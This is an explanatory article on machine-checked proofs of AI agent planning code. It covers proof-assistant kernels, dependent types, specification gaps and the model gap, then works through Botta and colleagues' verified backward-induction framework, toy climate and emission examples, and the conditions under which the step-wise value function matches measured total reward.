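# Machine-checked proofs of planning and decision code: which parts of an AI agent can be certified, and how much assurance that gives

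## What a proof assistant checks, and what an agent is made of

Formal verification uses logic to establish that a program does what a precise description requires. In the 1960s computer scientists wrote such proofs by hand, but the work did not scale because even a short program might require a long proof, as Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis recall in their *Turing Lecture*. A proof assistant is a program in which people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs. It takes over part of the labour and accepts a proof only if every step follows. The best known are Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle/HOL, Lean and Agda, and programmers use the language Idris in much the same way.

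An AI agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings, chooses actions in pursuit of an objective and carries them out. Researchers have proved theorems about some of the code that chooses actions, for instance that a planner always returns a best plan. Other parts of an agent learn their behaviour from data instead of following hand-written rules. How much assurance the planner theorem gives a pedestrian in front of a robot depends on exactly what the proof assistant checked and what else the agent consists of.

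### Program, specification, proof, kernel

A machine-checked proof about software involves a program, a specification, a proof and a kernel. The specification is the formal statement that the program should satisfy. The kernel is the small part of the proof assistant that does the final checking.

Finding a proof and checking one are separate jobs, and only the checking has to be reliable. People usually give high-level commands (tactics) instead of writing out every inference. The proof assistant searches for the small steps in between, and the kernel checks the assembled result. The search code can be large and full of mistakes. *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes* (Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, 2023) explains that in Isabelle, a bug in these tools can only lead to an error message when the kernel rejects the proof, not to an invalid proof. Lean follows the same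 principle. According to *What is the kernel?*, its kernel stores definitions and theorems, works out the type of each expression, evaluates expressions and decides whether two of them are equal by definition. These tasks are few enough that outsiders can write their own kernels and use them to re-check exported proofs.

The kernel therefore accepts or rejects a proof regardless of whether a professor or a language model wrote it. The process around the check needs more care. Lean's reference manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious, and for high-risk cases it recommends building them in a sandbox and comparing the result with a statement that someone wrote separately in a trusted environment. Kernels themselves have also had bugs.

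### Types as statements, programs as proofs

Rocq, Lean, Agda and Idris do their checking through types. (Isabelle rests on a different logic, with the same division of labour.) In most programming languages a type records what sort of thing a value is, such as an integer or a list of characters. A dependent type can mention values as well. Idris' *Introduction* uses the example of lists that carry their length in their type: `Vect n a` is the type of lists of exactly n elements of type a. A function that joins two such lists can have the type

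`Vect n a -> Vect m a -> Vect (n + m) a`

and a faulty version that lost an element on the way would not compile, because the lengths would not add up.

The same device can express much more than length. Here, in simplified notation, is the type of a function that returns the largest element of a non-empty list of natural numbers:

`largest : (l : List Nat) → l ≠ [] → { m : Nat | m ∈ l and every x ∈ l is ≤ m }`

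The function takes a list l and a proof that l is not empty. It returns a number m and a proof that m is in l and that nothing in l is larger than m. Rocq's introductory tour gives a sorting function a similar type, and the programmer must write the proofs as well as the code.

The type corresponds to the statement that every non-empty list of natural numbers has a largest element. A program of that type is a proof of the statement because, for any such list, it returns the largest element with evidence that it is the largest. Checking the proof is therefore the same operation as checking the program's type.

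The program takes the first element as its current best, goes through the rest, and replaces the best whenever it finds a larger element. The proof shows that the current best is always in the part of the list already seen and that nothing in that part exceeds it. Both facts hold at the start, when that part contains only the first element. They also hold after each step. If the new element is no larger than the current best, the best stays the same, and if it is larger, it becomes the best and exceeds everything before it. At the end, the part already seen is the whole list. Debian's *maximum.dfy*, an example file for the verification language Dafny, contains essentially this program, with the two facts written into the loop. It also includes a proof that the specification allows only one answer, because any two numbers that meet both conditions are equal.

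The specification needs both conditions. Without "m is in the list", a program that returned the sum of all the elements would pass, since no element in a list of natural numbers exceeds the sum. Without "nothing in the list exceeds m", a program could just return the first element. In both cases, the kernel would accept a valid proof that the wrong program met the weakened specification.

A specification can also be a theorem separate from the program. In *Init.Data.List.MinMax*, part of Lean's standard library, the function `List.max` requires a proof that the list is not empty, and a theorem next to it states that the result is the element that no other exceeds. Planning code needs this kind of function because a planner compares the available actions and takes the one with the highest value. The optimality proof in *Sequential Decision Problems, Dependent Types and Generic Solutions*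 (Botta, Jansson and colleagues, 2017) relies on one function that returns a value no available action exceeds and another that returns an action attaining it. If the set of actions is finite, a finite number of comparisons is enough to implement both.

No kernel checks whether a specification expresses what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a short definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 is a counterexample. The definition still compiles because it only states the claim, but a proof of it would not compile. A statement that is too weak is harder to catch, because it can be proved. The same post examines 290 theorems that OpenAI published with Lean code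 in October 2026. For around 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

A checked theorem also holds only relative to its axioms, which Lean lists with the command `#print axioms`. Three axioms are part of Lean's standard logic. An entry called `sorryAx` means that the proof, or something it depends on, has a gap. If an author added an axiom, the theorem is only as reliable as that axiom.

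### What testing, model checking and solvers can conclude

Most software is tested rather than proved correct. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Testing all 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, at tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of these multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so all of them had to be right. He concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. He added that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability roughly pᴺ. For a thousand components at 0.999 each, that is about 37 percent.

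Model checking uses exhaustive search instead of sampling or proofs. An engineer describes the system as a finite graph of states and transitions and writes the requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "these two processes are never in the critical section together" or "a process that tries to enter gets in eventually". A program then searches the whole graph and either confirms that the requirement holds or returns a counterexample, a run of the system that breaks it. Clarke and colleagues call these counterexamples invaluable, and some people use model checkers only to find them.

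The main difficulty is the number of states. A system of n processes with m states each may have mⁿ combined states, so ten robots with a hundred states each could have 10²⁰, while a search that stores states individually can handle about a million. Compact representations of the graph have made far larger systems tractable, as has abstraction, which leaves out inessential detail. The result still applies only to the model that somebody wrote, and usually to one finite size of it, whereas the argument about the largest element covers lists of every length.

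Automated solvers search for values that make a logical formula true. To verify a program with one, an engineer writes a formula that is true when an input meets the assumptions but leads to an output that breaks the specification. If the solver finds values that satisfy the formula, the program has a bug. The answer "unsatisfiable" means that no such input exists, which is as strong as a proof provided the answer is right. But solvers are built for power and speed, and according to Lean's tutorial, this often means sacrificing guaranteed soundness. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports that the solver z3, under certain non-default options, answers "unsatisfiable" for problems with integer division that have solutions.

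One remedy is a certificate, extra output from an unverified program that lets a verified checker confirm the answer. Certificates help a great deal, but they have a limit similar to the one in the Fermat example. Sundance, a new solver for program verification, silently ignored several commands in its input files. A verified checker correctly accepted the resulting certificate, because it was a valid refutation of a problem different from the one in the input files.

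In practice engineers mix these methods. Dafny relies on solvers, which is why the uniqueness lemma in the largest-element file has no written proof. Testing can check assumptions that a proof takes for granted. *Keel* (2026) describes a verified certificate checker that runs inside an operating system's kernel (its core, unrelated to a proof assistant's kernel). Its developers ran about 64 million mutated certificates through the compiled checker without a crash, a hang or a memory error. Those runs test the proof's assumption that the C code, once translated by a real compiler and run on real memory, behaves according to the formal description of C.

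### The parts of an agent

Botta and colleagues study sequential decision problems, in which a decision maker observes a state, selects an action, collects a reward and enters a new state at each of several steps. Their running example has five columns, a to e. From b, moving right leads to c and earns 3, and moving right twice and then ahead twice earns 16 in total. When outcomes are uncertain, the decision maker can't know which state will come next, so a fixed list of actions is of little use. The solution is then a policy, which gives an action for every state.

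Botta and colleagues' set-up contains the central parts of an agent. The world model is the function from a state and an action to the next state, or to a set or probability distribution of next states. The objective consists of the rewards and the way of adding them up, and the planner is the code that computes the policy. The mathematics takes everything else as given, including that the observed state is complete and correct and that the chosen action is carried out.

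A working agent needs further parts to bring this about. Perception, or state estimation, turns raw input into a state. A low-level controller turns a chosen action into detailed commands. Actuators, or tools in a software agent, act on the world. An agent may also have a guard, which is code that lets an action reach the actuators or tools only if it meets a stated condition. The table applies the division to a robot that delivers parcels and to a language-model agent that handles a shop's refunds by calling tools.

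| Part | Delivery robot | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Perception or state estimation | Cameras, wheel sensors and a network that locates the robot and nearby pedestrians | Code that gathers messages and tool results into one text, and the model's interpretation of that text |
| World model | A street map with estimated times for each crossing | Descriptions of the tools, plus what the model learned in training about shops and customers |
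| Objective | Reach the address soon and save battery | The shop's written instructions and the customer's request, weighed as training has shaped the model to weigh them |
| Planner | A route search over the map | The language model, which writes the next tool call |
| Low-level controller | A control loop that holds speed and heading | A program that turns the call into a network request and retries if it fails |
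| Guard | Code that brakes when an obstacle is too near | Code that blocks refunds above a limit unless a person approves |
| Actuators or tools | Motors, brakes, the lock on the lid | The payment system, email, the order database |

In the robot these are mostly separate programs, so an engineer can replace the route search without changing the cameras. In the refund agent a single trained network does most of what the first four rows describe, and its code has no marked boundary between the world model and the planning. The guard is a separate program in both.

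### If the assumptions hold, the code does X

Amazon Science's *How to integrate formal proofs into software development* defines formal verification as determining whether code will ever violate its specification on any input that meets the assumptions. Every theorem about agent code therefore has the form "if the assumptions hold, the code does X." For example, if a list is not empty, a function returns its largest element. For a planner, if states follow from actions as the world model describes and the rewards are correct, no other policy collects more reward than the one the planner returns.

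Suppose the delivery robot travels at 2 metres per second, its brakes slow it by at least 2 metres per second every second, and its distance sensor never overstates a distance by more than 10 centimetres. The robot then needs at most v²/2a = 1 metre to stop. A guard that brakes at once when the reading falls to 1.2 metres will stop the robot before it hits any stationary obstacle, and a proof assistant can check both the derivation and the code. But if wet leaves on the pavement halve the deceleration, the robot needs 2 metres to stop and hits the obstacle. The theorem is still true, but its assumption about the brakes was false. This difference between the world assumed in a proof and the world in which the system runs is called the model gap.

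Assumptions need different kinds of support. The proof assistant can enforce the condition that a list is not empty by requiring a proof from any code that calls the function. The sensor's accuracy is a contract, an assumption about one component's output that another component's proof relies on, and it needs support from a separate theorem or from measurements. Only measurement can support the assumption about the brakes. The step from source code to running program can also be an assumption. *Type Checking in Lean 4* points out that a proof about a Lean program requires trust only in the kernel, but applying it to the compiled program also requires trust in the compiler.

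A proof is therefore one item in an assurance case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The proof shows that X follows from the assumptions. Brake tests, field trials and human review of the specification are needed to check whether the assumptions hold on the street and whether X is what safety requires there.

*Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, by Brooker and Desai, describes this mixed approach at Amazon's cloud division. The division uses full proof for critical security boundaries and model checking, random testing, fault injection and monitoring of live systems elsewhere, often on the same product. For Cedar, its language for access permissions, engineers proved security properties of an implementation written in Dafny. The production version is a separate program written in Rust, which the engineers tested by comparing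 its answers with those of the Dafny version.

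## A planner proved optimal for many kinds of uncertainty at once

A planner's specification is unusually clear. No other policy should do better than the one it returns. In 1957 the mathematician Richard Bellman published a method for computing such policies, called backward induction, which settles the last decision first and works back to the present. Textbooks usually teach it through examples, so anyone with a new problem has to adapt it and write a new program. Botta and colleagues thought this error-prone, because most practitioners cannot show that their version returns optimal solutions. They wrote backward induction once, in Idris, with one proof of optimality that covers every problem a user can express in their framework.

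A companion paper, *Contributions to a computational theory of policy advice and avoidability* (Botta, Jansson and Ionescu, 2017), extends the framework and replaces the earlier version's unproved postulates with proofs. It deals with advice to governments, especially on climate. Advisers sometimes know only which outcomes are possible and sometimes also have probabilities for them. The planner handles both cases with the same code and proof.

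### A toy climate problem

*On the Correctness of Monadic Backward Induction* (Brede and Botta, 2020) gives an example small enough to solve by hand. The world is either Good or Bad, and at each step a decision maker chooses Low or High emissions. The reward depends on the action and the next state.

| State | Action | Possible next states (reward) |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Low | Good (3) |
| Good | High | Good (2) or Bad (0) |
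| Bad | Low | Good (3) or Bad (1) |
| Bad | High | Bad (0) |

The decision maker has no probabilities and wants to maximize the worst-case total reward. A solution is a sequence of policies, one for each step, because the best action may depend on how many steps remain as well as on the current state.

### One interface for several kinds of uncertainty

The transition function in this problem returns a list of possible next states. In a deterministic problem it would return a single state, and in a problem with probabilities it would return a probability distribution. To avoid writing three planners and three proofs, the code must use only operations that all three cases have in common. Functional programmers call the interface that Botta and colleagues chose a monad. It consists of a kind of container, written M, and three operations on it:

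- *Map* applies a function to everything in the container. For High in Good, mapping the reward function over [Good, Bad] gives [2, 0].
- *Wrap* puts one certain outcome into a container. The result is the list [Good], or a distribution that gives Good probability 1.
- *Flatten* turns a container of containers into a single container.

Flattening makes it possible to take several steps in a row. Suppose the decision maker chooses High in Good, which leads to [Good, Bad], and then chooses Low. Under Low, Good leads to [Good] and Bad leads to [Good, Bad], so the result is a list of lists, [[Good], [Good, Bad]], which flattens to [Good, Good, Bad]. If every two-way branch were a fair coin toss, flattening would also multiply the probabilities along each path, giving Good a probability of 3/4 and Bad a probability of 1/4.

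For a deterministic problem, the container is just the state itself, and wrapping and flattening change nothing, so the framework covers certainty as a special case. The operations must also obey a few laws, one of which is that wrapping a container and then flattening the result gives back the original. Fuzzy sets, which describe vague outcomes such as "a big increase in temperature", fit the interface too.

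Besides a monad, the planner needs a way to check whether a container is empty, whether a given state is in it, and whether a given property holds for every state in it. The optimality proof doesn't use flattening or the monad laws. Those matter for a separate function that computes every course of events that might result from following a policy sequence.

### What the user supplies

A user states a problem by filling in the components below. Their types are slightly simplified. Here t is the step number, x is a state, y is an action and x′ is a next state.

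| Component | Notation | In the toy problem |
|---|---|---|
| States possible at step t | `State t` | Good and Bad |
| Actions available in state x | `Ctrl t x` | Low and High |
| Transition function | `next t x y : M (State (t+1))` | The list of next states |
| Reward | `reward t x y x′ : Val` | The numbers in brackets |
| Addition of rewards, and the value of taking no steps | `⊕` and `zero` | Ordinary addition and 0 |
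| Comparison of values | `⊑` | "Less than or equal to" |
| Measure | `meas : M Val → Val` | The smallest number in the list |

Dependent types are useful here because the available states can depend on the step, and the available actions on the state. Brede and Botta illustrate this with a factory machine that must perform operations A, B, C and D once each, with B after A and D after C. A state is the sequence of operations performed so far. The type of actions in that state contains only the operations still allowed, so a policy that scheduled B before A would not compile.

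The measure turns a container of possible values into one value and expresses the decision maker's attitude to uncertainty. Suppose one action earns 10 or 0 with equal probability and another always earns 4. A decision maker who uses expected value prefers the first, which earns 5 on average, while one who looks at the worst case prefers the second. Botta and colleagues say advisers are responsible for explaining the choice of measure to the people who will act on the result, since the planner will optimise for whichever measure it receives.

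### The value of a policy sequence

The planner compares policy sequences by means of a value function. Write `p :: ps` for the sequence that starts with the policy p and continues with the sequence ps. The value function has two cases:

`val [] x = zero`

`val (p :: ps) x = meas (map (λx′. reward t x y x′ ⊕ val ps x′) (next t x y))`, where `y = p x`

An empty sequence has the value zero. For a longer sequence, the function looks up the action y that p prescribes in state x, and finds the possible next states. For each next state x′ it adds the immediate reward to the value of following ps from x′. This produces a container of values, which the measure reduces to one. (Brede and Botta later discovered that, for some measures, the number computed this way differs from the measure of total reward over whole runs, which is what decision makers usually mean to maximise.)

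A policy sequence ps is optimal if `val ps′ x ⊑ val ps x` for every state x and every other sequence ps′ of the same length. This is demanding because the same sequence must be at least as good as every alternative from every starting state.

In the toy problem, backward induction begins with one step left and uses those results for two steps.

| Steps left | State | Worst case with Low | Worst case with High | Best choice |
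|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | 3 | min(2, 0) = 0 | Low, value 3 |
| 1 | Bad | min(3, 1) = 1 | 0 | Low, value 1 |
| 2 | Good | 3 + 3 = 6 | min(2 + 3, 0 + 1) = 1 | Low, value 6 |
| 2 | Bad | min(3 + 3, 1 + 1) = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 | Low, value 2 |

Low is the best choice however many steps are left. Suppose the best values with n steps left are 3n from Good and n from Bad. With one more step, Low in Good gives 3 + 3n, while High gives min(2 + 3n, n) = n. In Bad, Low gives min(3 + 3n, 1 + n) = n + 1, while High gives n.

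A search through all policy sequences would reach the same answer much more slowly. With two states and two actions, each step has four possible policies, so ten steps have 4¹⁰ possible sequences, which is more than a million. Backward induction evaluates four combinations of state and action per step, forty in all, if it stores the values it has already computed.

### Why no other sequence does better

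The proof depends on optimal extensions. A policy p is an optimal extension of a policy sequence ps if no other first policy, followed by ps, has a higher value from any state. Bellman's principle is that if ps is optimal and p is an optimal extension of ps, then `p :: ps` is optimal.

The principle isn't obvious, because a rival sequence `p′ :: ps′` may differ from `p :: ps` both in its first policy and in everything after it. The proof changes the rival into `p :: ps` in two steps and shows that neither lowers its value.

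The first move keeps p′ and replaces ps′ with ps. Since ps is optimal, `val ps′ x′ ⊑ val ps x′` for every next state x′. The proof then needs to add the immediate reward to both sides without upsetting the order. This is where it uses the monotonicity of addition:

`if a ⊑ b and c ⊑ d, then a ⊕ c ⊑ b ⊕ d`

Now every possible next state has a total that is at least as high as before. To conclude that the measured value is at least as high too, the proof uses the monotonicity of the measure:

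`if f a ⊑ g a for every a, then meas (map f ma) ⊑ meas (map g ma)`

Here f gives the totals with ps′, g gives the totals with ps, and ma is the container of next states. The result is `val (p′ :: ps′) x ⊑ val (p′ :: ps) x`.

The other move replaces p′ with p, which cannot lower the value because p is an optimal extension of ps. Chaining the two inequalities gives `val (p′ :: ps′) x ⊑ val (p :: ps) x`, as the principle requires.

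The toy problem illustrates both moves. Suppose the rival starts in Good with two steps left and chooses High every time. Its worst-case value is min(2 + 0, 0 + 0) = 0. Switching the second choice to Low raises that value to min(2 + 3, 0 + 1) = 1, and switching the first to Low as well raises it to 6.

Both conditions can fail. If "adding" rewards meant multiplying them and some rewards were negative, a better future could produce a worse total, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the order. The measure condition rules out some reasonable-looking choices, such as the average minus the variance, which a cautious decision maker might use. Under this measure, two equally likely outcomes of 4 and 4 have the value 4. If the second outcome improves to 10, the average rises to 7 but the variance rises to 9, so the value falls to −2. The decision maker would turn down the improvement,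 and the best way to continue from each state would no longer be part of the best overall sequence. Botta and colleagues call the condition natural for any meaningful measure, and both expected value and worst case satisfy it. But investors do penalise variance in practice, so users can't assume their measure satisfies it.

With Bellman's principle in place, the planner itself is short. Let `optExt` be a function that computes an optimal extension of any policy sequence. Then:

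`backwardsInduction t 0 = []`

`backwardsInduction t (n+1) = optExt ps :: ps`, where `ps = backwardsInduction (t+1) n`

The correctness proof is by induction on the number of steps. For zero steps, the only sequence is the empty one, which is optimal because every value is at least as good as itself. For n + 1 steps, the planner has already computed a sequence for the last n steps, which is optimal by the induction hypothesis. The planner then puts an optimal extension in front, and Bellman's principle shows that the longer sequence is optimal. The argument is the same whether M is a single state, a list or a probability distribution. A user who proves that a new problem meets the required conditions gets the theorem for that problem without a new induction.

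### Dead ends and states that never occur

Mathematicians had accepted Bellman's principle for decades, so the formalisation was more useful for exposing unstated assumptions than for confirming the theorem. An earlier version of the framework assumed that a decision maker can always take another step. Botta and colleagues had to drop this assumption when they allowed the states to change over time.

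Their example uses the five columns a to e from the previous section, where a decision maker can stay in a column or move to a neighbouring one, but here only column e exists at step 3, and only columns a, b and c exist at step 6. Someone who starts in a can get no further than c by step 2, and no move from c leads to e. Someone who starts in b can reach e only by moving right three times. A person working on paper would probably just avoid the dead ends, but a policy in Idris is a function that must return an action for every state it accepts, and in a dead end there is no action to return.

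The solution was to define which states allow the decision maker to continue. Every state is viable for zero steps. A state is viable for n + 1 steps if it has an action that has at least one possible next state and leads only to states viable for n steps. Without the requirement of at least one next state, an action that led nowhere would qualify, because "all next states are viable" is true when there are none.

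Reachability, by contrast, depends on earlier steps. Every state at step 0 is reachable, and so is every possible result of an action taken in a reachable state. Reachability is mainly used to avoid unnecessary computation. In another example from the policy-advice paper, a decision maker in the middle column c can go left or right, but b leads only to a, d leads only to e, and a and e lead only to themselves. From step 2 onwards the system is always in a or e, so computing policies for b, c and d at those steps would be wasteful.

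Both notions became part of the type of a policy:

`(x : State t) → Reachable x → Viable (n+1) x → GoodCtrl t x n`

A policy takes a state, a proof that the state is reachable and a proof that it is viable for the remaining steps. It returns a "good" control, an action paired with a proof that every possible next state is viable for the steps left after that action. The type checker rejects a ten-step plan from a state that allows only two steps, so the program cannot run out of actions halfway.

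This guarantee is relative to the world model. If a delivery robot slides on ice into a position that is unreachable in its model, the theorem doesn't cover what the robot should do there, because no proof of reachability exists for that position. Viability can also be too strict. If one of an action's possible outcomes is a dead end, the decision maker may not use that action, even if the outcome's probability is one in a billion. A state is not viable if this rules out all its actions. Botta and colleagues noticed that a tiny disturbance could therefore turn a solvable problem into one the framework rejects, and they left open how to relax the definition.

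Botta and colleagues also use reachability and viability to discuss goals without rewards. They consider rewards the weakest part of the set-up in climate policy, where damage and prosperity are hard to value. People may find it easier to name the future states they want to avoid. They call a future state avoidable from the current one if some other state is reachable at the same step and viable for a chosen number of further steps. The program can decide whether a state is avoidable if there are finitely many states and actions and it can perform a few basic checks on containers.

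This definition of "avoidable" is weaker than the everyday meaning. In the toy problem, it counts staying in Bad as avoidable because a decision maker there who chooses Low may reach Good, even though under every policy the world could stay Bad forever. A government that wanted a guarantee would need a stronger definition, which requires that some policy keep the system out of the harmful state whatever happens.

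### What the proof needs from the problem

The optimality proof assumes that `optExt` finds a best action in every reachable and viable state. Botta and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because maximisation is not computable in most cases. The framework includes code for the easy case, in which each state has finitely many actions and any two values can be compared. A steering angle can take infinitely many values, so engineers usually replace the range with a finite set, such as one angle per degree. The theorem then shows only that no policy restricted to those angles does better than the planner's.

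Each action must also have finitely many possible next states, and the user must fix the number of steps in advance. Brede and Botta regard the fixed number as a genuine limitation. A game of tic-tac-toe ends after at most nine moves, but nobody knows beforehand after exactly how many. (Schäffeler and Abdulaziz verified solvers for problems with no last step at all.)

A fixed horizon can also distort the advice, because the planner assigns no value to anything that happens after the last step. A five-step planner may recommend using up a resource in the fifth step. This is optimal for the problem as stated, but the user has to decide whether that is the right problem to solve.

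The amount of computation is a more practical obstacle. Suppose the delivery robot's state consists of a position on a 100 by 100 grid, one of eight headings and one of a hundred battery levels. That makes 8 million states. Adding one pedestrian, who could be in any of the 10,000 grid positions, raises the number to 80 billion, and the planner must find a best action for each state it cannot rule out. Botta and colleagues acknowledge that backward induction is often intractable.

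For finite state spaces, they offer a faster version that stores results in a table. Its running time grows only in proportion to the number of steps, but it had no machine-checked proof. They suggest running the slow, verified program on small problems and comparing its answers with those of the fast one. This is a sensible test, but it does not prove the fast version correct.

Users can also weaken the guarantee. The framework keeps the computation separate from the proofs, so they can run the planner before proving that the problem meets all the conditions. Users who feel confident may also postulate a condition, such as the one that defines viability, instead of proving it. The optimality theorem then depends on that postulate, and if it is false, the program can return a poor policy without any error message.

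Idris was a young language with few verified libraries, so Botta and colleagues had to write their own non-negative fractions, finite types and bounded numbers before they could state even small example problems.

### Emission policies

The policy-advice paper includes a worked example with probabilities. At each step a decision maker either freezes emissions or increases them by one unit. The world starts in a good state and cannot recover once it has turned bad. A good world stays good with probability 0.99 per step while cumulative emissions are zero, and with probability 0.10 once they are above zero. The reward for each step is 1 if the world is good at the end of it and 0.5 if it is bad, plus 0.1 for freezing or 0.3 for increasing. The measure is expected value.

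Over five steps, the program recommends freezing emissions at the first four and increasing them at the last, as long as the world is good. In a bad world it recommends an increase every time, since there is nothing left to protect. The world is still good at the end with probability 0.95, and in that case the total reward is 4 × 1.1 + 1.3 = 5.7. The increase at the last step results from the fixed horizon, because extra emissions only raise the risk from the following step onwards, and here there is none.

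The program also prints every other course of events that the policies allow, with its probability and reward, which shows how the advice depends on the assumptions. If the chance of staying in a good world at zero emissions drops from 99 percent to about 65 percent, freezing is no longer optimal in either state, because the world is then likely to turn bad whatever the decision maker does, and restraint gives up more reward than it preserves. The theorem rules out a mistake in the planning algorithm as the source of the advice, but no proof can determine which percentage is right. This example also has weaker assurance because it uses rounded floating-point numbers for speed and checks only that the probabilities add up to something positive.

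In *The impact of uncertainty on optimal emission policies*, Botta, Jansson and Ionescu (2018) applied the framework to a more detailed, though still stylised, emission problem. They compared three sources of uncertainty: whether governments can carry out their decisions, whether effective technologies for reducing emissions will be available, and what happens when cumulative emissions pass a critical threshold. They found that uncertainty about carrying out decisions had the greatest influence on the optimal policies, and that uncertainty about the consequences of passing the threshold tends to make early reductions less rewarding.

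These results show how the optimal policy changes when one assumption changes. A verified planner suits this purpose well because, when two runs produce different policies, the researchers can look for the cause in the world model or the rewards instead of the algorithm. Brede and Botta report another application, to solar radiation management (reflecting some sunlight away from the Earth) when the climate may have tipping points whose exact locations are unknown.

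## When the proved objective is not the intended one

The 2017 optimality theorem is about the value function `val`, which applies the measure at every step. Control theory textbooks instead define the goal as the expected total reward, the sum of the rewards along each possible course of events, averaged over all of them. In those books the step-by-step formula is part of the algorithm, and the author has to show that it computes the expected total reward. Botta and colleagues used the formula as the specification. They described the aim in prose as maximising the sum of the rewards over all steps, but they proved no theorem connecting `val` with that sum.

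In 2019 Brede and Botta gave an introduction to verified decision making at the Université catholique de Louvain, where Marina Martínez Montero asked whether the two quantities were the same. Brede and Botta answered in an October 2021 journal paper that the quantities agree for the average and the worst case, but not for every measure the framework allowed.

### One plan, valued at 13 and at 21

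Brede and Botta call the general version of the textbook objective the measured total reward:

`val′ ps x = meas (totals ps x)`

Here `totals ps x` is the container of total rewards, one for each course of events that can follow from state x under the policy sequence ps. The measure is applied once, at the end.

The counterexample uses the toy climate problem from the previous section. The world starts in Good, and the plan is High, then Low, then High, regardless of the state. Five courses of events are possible.

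| After High | After Low | After High | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (2) | Good (3) | Good (2) | 7 |
| Good (2) | Good (3) | Bad (0) | 5 |
| Bad (0) | Good (3) | Good (2) | 5 |
| Bad (0) | Good (3) | Bad (0) | 3 |
| Bad (0) | Bad (1) | Bad (0) | 1 |

So `val′` is `meas [7, 5, 5, 3, 1]`, while `val` works through the branches from the inside out:

`meas [2 + meas [3 + meas [2, 0]], 0 + meas [3 + meas [2, 0], 1 + meas [0]]]`

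If the measure is the smallest number in the list, `val′` and `val` are both 1. If it is the plain sum, the measured total reward `val′` is 7 + 5 + 5 + 3 + 1 = 21. In `val`, the first branch gives 2 + (3 + 2) = 7 and the second gives 0 + (3 + 2) + (1 + 0) = 6, for a total of 13. The difference of 8 arises because two courses of events share the first 2, and two share each of the 3s, so `val′` counts these rewards twice while `val` counts them once.

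The sum is an odd way to judge uncertain outcomes, since a longer list of possibilities gets a higher value. But it is monotone, and Botta and colleagues had told users they could use any monotone measure.

### Three conditions for agreement

Brede and Botta proved that `val` and `val′` are equal for every plan and every starting state if the measure meets three conditions:

1. A certain outcome keeps its value: `meas (wrap v) = v`.
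2. Measuring nested uncertainty all at once or in stages gives the same result: `meas (flatten mm) = meas (map meas mm)`.
3. Adding a constant to every outcome adds it to the measured value: `meas (map (v ⊕) m) = v ⊕ meas m`, for every non-empty container m.

The sum fails the third condition, because adding 1 to both numbers in [2, 0] raises the sum by 2. A "modified maximum", which returns the largest number plus 1, fails the first condition.

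The plain average of a list fails the second. Flattening the nested list [[1], [2, 3]] and then averaging gives 2, but averaging in stages gives inner averages of 1 and 2.5, whose average is 1.75. Brede and Botta think this case is important because averaging a list looks like a harmless way to treat outcomes as equally likely. Flattening a list loses the information that 2 and 3 share one branch. A probability distribution keeps it by giving 1 a probability of 1/2 and giving 2 and 3 a probability of 1/4 each, so the expected value is 1.75 either way.

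In category theory, the first two conditions make the measure an Eilenberg–Moore algebra of the monad, which means it collapses containers of values in a way that is consistent with wrapping and flattening. The third condition makes "add v" a map that preserves this structure.

The proof is by induction on the length of the plan. For an empty plan, `val′` is `meas (wrap zero)`, which is `zero` by the first condition. For a longer plan, write mx for the container of next states and `r x′` for the immediate reward. Then `val′ (p :: ps) x` is

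`meas (flatten (map (λx′. map (r x′ ⊕) (totals ps x′)) mx))`

The second condition replaces the single measurement by one for each next state and another over the results:

`meas (map (λx′. meas (map (r x′ ⊕) (totals ps x′))) mx)`

The third takes the immediate reward out of the inner measurement:

`meas (map (λx′. r x′ ⊕ meas (totals ps x′)) mx)`

The remaining inner term, `meas (totals ps x′)`, is `val′ ps x′`, which equals `val ps x′` by the induction hypothesis. The whole line is then the definition of `val (p :: ps) x`. Since the planner's result is optimal for `val`, it is also optimal for the measured total reward.

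Backward induction can be correct even when not all three conditions hold, which answers a question Brede and Botta left open. With the modified maximum, `val` is the largest total plus the number of steps, and `val′` is the largest total plus 1. The two functions differ by the same amount for all plans of a given length, so they rank those plans identically. The numbers 13 and 21 alone therefore don't show that the planner can choose badly.

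### A wrong plan with a valid proof

The following example, which is original and not Brede and Botta's, shows that it can. Suppose a cautious decision maker measures uncertain rewards by adding half the worst case to half the average. In the first step, a fair coin toss leads to state V or state U, with no reward. V then gives a reward of 0. In U, the decision maker can take a certain 4 or accept a gamble with equal chances of 10 and 0.

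| Choice in U | Value seen from U | `val` at the start | `val′` at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble | 2.5 | 0.625 | 1.25 |

At U, the gamble has a worst case of 0 and an average of 5, so its value is 2.5, and backward induction takes the sure 4 instead. Over the whole problem, that plan yields a total of 0 or 4 with equal probability. Its worst case is 0 and its average is 2, so its value is 1. The plan that takes the gamble yields a total of 10 with probability 1/4 and 0 with probability 3/4. Its worst case is also 0, but its average is 2.5, so its value is 1.25, which is higher than that of the plan the planner returned.

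The coin may lead to V, so the worst total is 0 whatever the decision maker does in U, and turning down the gamble only lowers the average. But backward induction evaluates U on its own, where the gamble reduces the worst case from 4 to 0.

The measure is monotone, because if no outcome gets worse, neither the worst case nor the average can fall. The 2017 theorem therefore applies, and the sure 4 is optimal for `val`. The first and third conditions also hold, because a certain outcome is its own worst case and average, and adding a constant shifts both by that constant. The second condition fails. Flattening the gamble plan before measuring it gives 1.25, but measuring in stages gives half of 0 plus half of the average of 0 and 2.5, which is 0.625.

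### What the formalisation contributed

This episode can be read as an argument for formal methods. Because `val` was an exact definition, Martínez Montero's question had a definite answer. Brede and Botta could run both functions on the same plan, find the mismatch, and add an equality theorem to the old proof without redoing it.

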